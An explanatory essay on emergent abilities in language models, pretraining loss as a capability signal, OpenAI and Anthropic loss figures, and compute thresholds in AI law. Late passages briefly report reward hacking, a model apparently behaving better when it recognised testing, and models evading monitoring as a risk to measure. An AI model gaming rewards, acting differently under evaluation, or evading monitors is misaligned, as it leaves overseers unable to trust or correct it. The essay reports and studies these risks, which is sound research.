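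Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One of these networks was LeNet, the family of digit readers that began with LeCun's networks of 1989. Its accuracy on single digits rises smoothly with the number of parameters, but an "emergent" ability appeared when they gave credit only for reading a whole set of up to five digits correctly. A network that reads 60% of digits correctly gets 8% of five-digit zip codes right, and one that reads 95% gets 77%.

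These tests show that scoring alone can produce the kind of graph that Ganguli and Wei published, but not how often it does. The 92% is the share of claims that relied on two particular scores, whether or not the jumps vanish under a different score. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two scores, most claims would involve them even if every jump were real. The group could rescore only models whose outputs were available, which excluded Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. They also warned that some jumps may be flukes, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, score and model family. They put the number at about a million, though the figures they give multiply to about 88,000. They said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

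The effect still occurs in recent models. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, gave several current models problems whose answers have many parts. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single model passed, while a score that gave partial credit rose smoothly. They also calculated that if the chance of error on each part falls as scale^(−α), an answer with k parts needs k^(1/α) times the scale to be as reliable as a one-part answer. With α = 0.5, a four-part answer needs 16 times the scale. The compute at which a score starts to rise sharply therefore depends on how many parts the test requires to be correct at once, so it is a poor measure of any minimum compute that the skill itself requires.

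### Whole answers and jumps that remain

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted much of this argument in the Windows on Theory post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, but denied that it makes all sudden jumps in ability illusory. He compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost one. People often care about whether a model clears the hurdle, because a program with one wrong line may not run, and one false step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin everything after it.

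Barak's reply is about usefulness, so the skill itself could still improve smoothly. But his point does create a problem for forecasting. Schaeffer's group could smooth the addition graph because a sum has obvious parts, its digits. For a harder task, researchers may not know which smaller steps it requires until a model has done it, so they would have nothing to measure in advance.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the scoring explanation and found evidence for and against it. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near chance, so the scores did not reflect some of the progress. But they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice with no intermediate steps to get wrong.

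Some sudden changes still appear under a smoother score. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) plotted the probability that models gave to the right answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They still saw no improvement up to a certain point and improvement after it. This is evidence about the skill, because the probability has no cut-off that could create the effect. Snell's group modelled the pattern as a flat line that bends into a slope, so the improvement starts suddenly but is then gradual.

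### Sudden changes inside a network

Researchers can also look for jumps inside a network while it trains. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied how models learn to use earlier text. Each Transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mr Okafor" and the latest token is "Mr", the head makes "Okafor" more likely. This usually takes two layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first record, at each position, which token came just before that position.

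Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the loss curve also showed a bump. In the same period, the models gained most of their ability to learn from context, which Olsson's group measured by how much better the models predicted tokens late in a passage than early ones. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. The evidence that these heads cause the improvement is stronger for small models than for large ones.

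This change in skill is real and fairly sudden, and it was measured by loss, which has no pass/fail threshold. But it happened in models of every size with more than one layer. A graph comparing fully trained models of different sizes would not show it, because they would all have already changed. The minimum size, if there is one, is two layers, and adding the second takes very little compute.

Alethea Power and colleagues found a more extreme case, which they named grokking, in a network trained to do division in clock arithmetic. On a clock with seven hours, 3 divided by 4 is 6, because 4 × 6 = 24, which is three full turns plus 3 hours. The network soon answered all its training problems correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. After much longer training, it answered nearly all the new ones correctly too. Early stopping, the usual protection against overfitting, would have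 ended the run before the network learned to solve new problems.

Grokking looks like a sudden jump in skill, but there are signs of gradual progress underneath. Barak and colleagues trained networks on parity, the odd-or-even task on which Sutskever's networks had failed at 31 bits. Both the error and the loss dropped abruptly, but the weights on the bits that mattered had been growing steadily beforehand. Neel Nanda and colleagues found similar measures of hidden progress in a network that grokked. Even a continuous score such as loss can therefore miss gradual changes inside a network, and a researcher who doesn't know what else to measure will see only the jump.

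*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change sharply at the same time. A single badly chosen score could hardly produce this, so it is evidence that the network itself reorganizes, though only in small models.

### The role of chance

Most graphs of ability against size include only one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small Transformers to find out what such graphs leave out. The models differed in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each size.

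At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models doing well on the longer numbers and others failing almost completely. As models grew, the share of successful models and their average score both rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose successful models score 90% and failures score 5%, and the chance of success is 20% for small models, 50% for medium ones and 80% for large ones. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 48% to 73%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will get 5%, 5% and 90% about a third of the time, and may report a sudden new ability. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments on a counting task, one seed produced a sharp jump and another a nearly straight line.

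The two clusters remained when the group replaced the all-or-nothing score with the highest loss on any token of the answer. The models therefore seem to differ in whether they have learned the method. The group also found a real minimum size. Models with one layer never succeeded on the longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful models appeared abruptly at three layers or, in the experiments on width, at two attention heads per layer. Most models succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a graph of single runs would have put these minimums too high.

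To test language models, the group took two public models from the Qwen family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced their last attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, and did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the smaller models scored close to 0% and the rest scored at least 25%. All the larger models scored around chance or better. The models near 0% did far worse than guessing because they had not learned to reply with one of the options, so the experiment is mostly about learning a format rather than facts.

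Changing the mixture of data had the same effect as changing the model's size. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models failed, and when they made up more than 20%, all of them succeeded. This is evidence against a fixed minimum of compute, because a better mixture made a larger model unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large models from scratch with many seeds. Eighty runs of GPT-3 would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is far beyond a university's budget, although it is a twentieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

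Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that abilities appear when a model learns sparse attention patterns. They used Pythia, a set of public language models with saved copies from 154 points in training, and chose five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model saw a sequence of digits, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to continue it. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds.

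The probability of the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The group then took the copy from just before the change and replaced the attention patterns of 16 of its attention heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, even though all the other weights were still the old ones. The earlier copy apparently already had most of what it needed, except for attention to the right parts of the text.

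Researchers got a clearer view from an artificial task, in which a small Transformer received 16 bits and had to produce 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was odd. The network's loss stayed flat for long periods and fell in steps. The researchers examined one step and found that two attention heads had begun attending to the three bits that determine one of the outputs. When they biased the attention towards the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. Without that help, gradient descent has little to guide it until the network attends to all three bits, which is the same difficulty Sutskever had noticed with parity.

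The results on Pythia are the best evidence here that a language model can gain a skill suddenly. They are also evidence against the idea that each skill takes a fixed amount of compute, since models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, learned the same skill at different times or never learned it. But the abilities tested were simple, and GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Nobody knows whether complicated abilities such as programming depend on a few such patterns or on thousands. If a model learns thousands of them at different times, the overall ability could improve smoothly even if the model learns each one suddenly.

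### Predicting an ability in advance

Once models have begun to improve on a task, researchers can often predict how much better larger models will do. Prediction is harder when every existing model still does no better than chance. Snell and colleagues approached this problem by fine-tuning existing models on examples of the task. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage than models that only saw a few examples in their input, and training on more examples made this happen earlier still.

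They described a model's score with the bent line

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise. They used loss as the measure of scale because it tracks abilities more closely than compute does. The bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D, according to

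E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. The researcher measures the bend for several values of D and extends the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

Suppose the bend is at a loss of 2.4 with 4,000 examples, 2.3 with 1,000 and 2.2 with 250. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the bend by 0.1, which corresponds to an α of 1. Going from 250 examples to 5 is a fiftyfold cut, or about 2.8 fourfold cuts, so the curve puts the bend at about 1.92. A model given only five examples in its prompt is therefore forecast to start beating chance when its pretraining loss falls below about 1.92.

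Snell's group tried this on four benchmarks that larger models were already known to succeed on: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, a set of school mathematics problems and a grammar test. They fitted the curve using only models too weak to beat chance without fine-tuning. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss, and some were much closer. In the best cases, the method worked with models that had used a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. That is useful, but an error of 0.1 is not small, since by Kaplan's scaling law, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes nearly three times the compute.

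The experiment also bears on whether abilities need a minimum amount of compute. The models had too little pretraining to do the tasks from a prompt alone, but fine-tuning on a few hundred to a few thousand examples was often enough for them to succeed. The point at which an ordinary model begins to succeed therefore depends on how people train and test it.

Other results suggest ways to forecast performance on some tasks with less computation. If an answer consists of known parts, researchers can measure accuracy on one part and use Schaeffer's formula to estimate when whole answers will become common. They can also detect low accuracy by giving a weak model many more questions. A model with 0.1% accuracy will probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions but should get about ten right out of 10,000. Zhao's results suggest training many small models with different seeds, since a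 few successes would show that models can learn an ability before a typical model has it. Zhao and colleagues argued that a forecast should give both the chance that a model will learn the skill and how well it will perform if it does.

The 2026 work explains jumps better than it predicts them. Baherwani and colleagues could bring out an ability slightly before it appeared naturally, but they had to copy the attention patterns from a later version of the same model. Alpay and Alakkad's formula gives the scale at which a score will pass a chosen threshold, but only if one already knows how fast the errors are falling.

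All of these methods require researchers to choose the task first, and Snell's also needs a set of solved examples. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a language model accepts any input, so its developers may not know about an ability until somebody asks for it. They gave the example of a fantasy game built on GPT-3, where players found they could get the game to discuss any subject with the right inputs.

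## Compute, prediction loss and the appearance of abilities, 2023 to 2026

Pretraining loss might predict even abilities that nobody has thought to test for. It is a single number that developers can measure before post-training begins. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, introduces it as a possible way to know that a model has reached a new stage before anyone tests it on a particular task. This would work only if abilities follow loss closely, and it would improve on existing practice only if they follow loss more closely than they follow training compute.

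### Equal loss, equal ability

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared saved copies of three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores, regardless of size. On most tests the scores rose steadily as the loss fell, but on four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold also appeared under scores that give partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain it.

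The result is evidence against using compute to predict abilities, because models trained with very different amounts of compute can reach the same loss. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts about the same loss for a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens as for one with 20 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. Training the smaller model takes about three times as much compute. If Du and colleagues are right, the two will be about equally able, although a ranking by compute would put the smaller one well ahead.

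"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that appears in models with lower loss and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from models with higher loss. The relationship it found between loss and ability holds only for models with the same architecture, training text and tokenizer. A loss of 2.2 on its text corresponds to a different loss on another company's text. The paper also covered only pretraining, whereas today's models go through a great deal of further training.

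### OpenAI's record

In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code. Pachocki pointed out that training a predictor is equivalent to training a compressor. A program can store a text using −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so well-predicted text takes little space. Lowering the log-perplexity from 0.99 to 0.76 reduces the storage needed from 1.43 to 1.10 bits per token, or by 23%.

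*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarizes the OpenAI milestones in the table. The figure for an unreleased model comes from 机器之心. The last two columns follow from the first.

| Log-perplexity | Model or ability | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | New abilities in mathematics and hacking | Below 2.23 | Above 45% |
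| About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.732 | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 2.08 | 48% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further major abilities expected | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The improvements in loss look small because they are averages per token. Over a 20-token line of code, a difference of 0.23 adds up to 4.6, and e^4.6 is about 100. A model with a loss of 0.76 therefore gives a typical line about 100 times the probability that GPT-3.5 gave it.

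A perplexity of 2 need not mark any special change in ability just because it is equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss. If the models were tested on code that was harder to predict, they would all have higher perplexities but the same abilities.

OpenAI matched abilities to losses only after seeing both. Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which ability would appear at which loss applies to every milestone reached so far. Pachocki made his forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 in advance, but he didn't name an ability, so almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it. A proper test would require naming a task and a loss before the model exists.

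### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the nonprofit evaluator METR, and a colleague fitted two straight lines to the prediction loss of OpenAI's 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR later put the ratio at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

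Starting from 0.732 in November 2026, the faster rate reaches 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, which would put Pachocki's next range in early 2027. The slower rate takes about 17 and 28 months, which would put that range in 2028 and 2029.

Under a power-law scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should make the loss fall more slowly over time, not faster. If the exponent that Kaplan's group found in 2020 applied to this code, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods.

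One explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said AI is taking on more of the work of improving algorithms. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of discoveries about training as early as 2027. These statements are mostly about the future. The main evidence that AI contributed to the fall in early 2026 is that coding agents were becoming much better at the time.

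A pseudonymous writer, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its problems, applied two years of human research and then used its existing computing power for a few larger runs. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

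OpenAI's figures give this account some support. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released within about a year of each other, then changed little until GPT-5.2. METR's slow rate is thus the average of one large drop and a long flat stretch, and the fall in 2026 could be the end of an unusual pause. We may be able to tell the explanations apart in 2027, because the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up a backlog of research, whereas AI systems that make discoveries should get better at it with each new model.

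Part of the acceleration could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. GPT-4o splits text into tokens using a larger vocabulary than the one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the switch. If, for example, the larger vocabulary encodes the same code in 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would be only 0.859 per old token. Its improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of almost nothing, which would make the years before 2026 look less flat and the acceleration smaller. The switch couldn't explain a fall in loss between models that share a vocabulary.

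OpenAI also acknowledged that its set of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Don't Worry About the Vase considers possible but unlikely. Every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the results similarly. A change in training data is harder to rule out, because a model trained on more code could predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at anything else. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from work such as deciding how much code to include.

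OpenAI plotted loss against dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis.

### Abilities that loss misses

Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws at OpenAI, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In December 2026 he replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's prediction losses and arguing that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. His best examples are four OpenAI models, whose figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

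| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's version of one by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the method for a similar index of mathematics tests. Each model gets an ability θ, and each question gets a difficulty b and a slope a. A computer chooses these numbers so that a model's chance of answering a question correctly comes out close to

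1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 1, it is 88% for a model two units above the difficulty and 12% for one two units below. A strong model can therefore still get a meaningful score after mastering the easier tests. The researchers rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the score rose by 22 points, more than the gap between those two reference models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to work through problems in writing before answering. GPT-4.5, a larger model without this training, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. At that ratio, gaining 22 points from pretraining alone would require the loss to fall by about 0.06, which would take nearly three years at METR's slower rate, whereas OpenAI released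 o3 less than a year after GPT-4o.

Post-training may not account for all of the 22 points. Epoch AI points out that within the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer. These changes depend on one another, since a longer answer helps little until the model has learned to use the extra length. None of them affects pretraining loss.

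The gain may also be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate trends for ordinary and reasoning models described progress best, with a sudden jump between them and two to three times the pace afterwards. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and progress on it did not speed up. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

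### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic also measured loss on its own code, so its figures cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 in early 2024. 机器之心 gives the losses and capability scores for later models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
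| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Models with much lower loss clearly have greater ability. All the models at 0.250 or below score far higher than all those at 0.279. Smaller differences in loss are only loosely related to scores. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5 with a fall in loss of 0.002, and Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 with a fall of 0.011. The unreleased model from August predicts code better than Opus 5.5 but scores lower. The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores differ by more than 10 points.

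These results don't contradict those of Du and colleagues, who compared models after the same kind of pretraining. Anthropic's models differ in post-training, and perhaps in architecture and data too. The results do mean that an ability could appear at a higher loss in next year's models than in this year's.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.02 a year from March 2023 to April 2026 and, counting unreleased models, by about 0.04 a year from then until November. That rate only about doubled, a smaller acceleration than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the contrast may arise because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This fits the idea that OpenAI's loss then fell so fast because the company was catching up on delayed research. Anthropic's acceleration still needs an explanation, and AI-assisted research is one possibility.

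It is also puzzling that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a break in early 2026 like the one in OpenAI's loss. On 5 December three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. This could hide an acceleration in the gains from lower loss. For example, if a hypothetical company's models gained 10 points in one year from better use of long answers and 2 from lower loss, then 2 and 10 the next year, the index would rise by 12 points in both years even though the contribution from loss had grown fivefold. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its reports.

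Progress in the two skills may also have come at different times in different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that has continued since 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's about twice as fast in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents that help with research, but nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because agents were not good enough then. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic had it later. The data for Anthropic are sparse and noisy, so this remains a guess.

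### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on prediction loss, and promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to 机器之心, he argued that loss covers many abilities in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and could give early warning of emergent abilities not yet found in testing. Companies can also measure it before reinforcement learning, when a model may first become risky.

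Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he had three objections to using it as a limit. The table of OpenAI models illustrates the first, since a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Second, developers could easily make the pretraining loss look worse without making the final product worse. They could lower the learning rate differently at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use test code in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a poor figure wouldn't hurt the company. To make a capability index look worse, a developer would have to sell a worse product or deliberately cheat on the tests, and auditors have a better chance of catching that cheating.

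Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to train smaller models harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. Kaplan compared four models that had been post-trained together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He called this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

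OpenAI has a serious reason to worry about pretraining too, because it found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepted this finding but replied that the models used as monitors would also improve, and that restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted would be riskier. The evidence so far doesn't settle which danger is greater.

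### What legal compute thresholds are for

Existing laws base their thresholds on training compute instead of loss. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

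California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold, and 机器之心 reported in December 2026 that both states still used it.

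Neither threshold is based on a claim that abilities appear at that amount of compute. The European rule is a presumption, and a developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below 10²⁵ because of its benchmark results, its number of users or other evidence. California's figure defines which models the law covers. The same figure appeared in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, when it was higher than the training compute of any known model. Lawmakers chose it to cover the next generation of models, regardless of what those models would be able to do.

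Compute appeals to lawmakers mainly because a developer knows it before training a model, whereas capability scores require testing the trained model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer knows before starting that the European duties will apply.

A compute threshold also exempts people who could not afford to build a powerful model. Suppose a chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $11 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $110 million. Few universities or small companies would reach either by accident. For this purpose, compute only has to separate possible frontier models from the rest, so small errors in ranking two large models don't matter much.

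### How better methods weaken the thresholds

Compute works less well as a filter when methods improve quickly. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. If the saving is tenfold each year, as Ho more recently guessed, that will happen in one year. A fixed threshold therefore misses increasingly capable models. But as computing power grows, more models also exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, Claude 3 Opus passed the European threshold in 2024, and many of today's far more capable models may fall below California's.

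McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to IT之家, he said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks the company trains models more efficiently, though he can't see other companies' figures.

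According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies use huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore need an enormous data centre to discover a method but much less compute to use it, and a threshold for single training runs would cover only the second step.

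Post-training weakens the thresholds in a different way. Both laws count the compute it uses, so a company can't avoid the thresholds by moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the laws count every operation equally, even though an operation in one stage may add far more ability than one in the other. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, which also affects what a reasoning model can do. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 depends on both post-training and the compute used to answer questions.

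Proposed international agreements face the same difficulty. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which researchers could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less compute than people assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had thought, so a pause in development could not last as long.

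Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods discovered since then have cut the requirement to a third. If both guesses are right, a rival would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2, so monitoring large clusters would remain useful. Each further improvement in methods would, however, allow smaller clusters to train such models.

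Nesov's calculation depends on a minimum that holds for one set of methods at one time. Nobody has found a minimum that holds for every method, and one could not be found from OpenAI's or Anthropic's loss curve, because both leave out compute.

Kaplan proposed that companies keep loss as an early warning and also measure overall ability after post-training, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would also test unreleased models. These measures are closer to what lawmakers care about than an operation count, but they all require thorough testing. Regulators would still need a simple rule for deciding which developers must do that testing, and a compute threshold can serve as one if regulators lower it as methods improve. The AI Act already allows the Commission to change its threshold for this reason.
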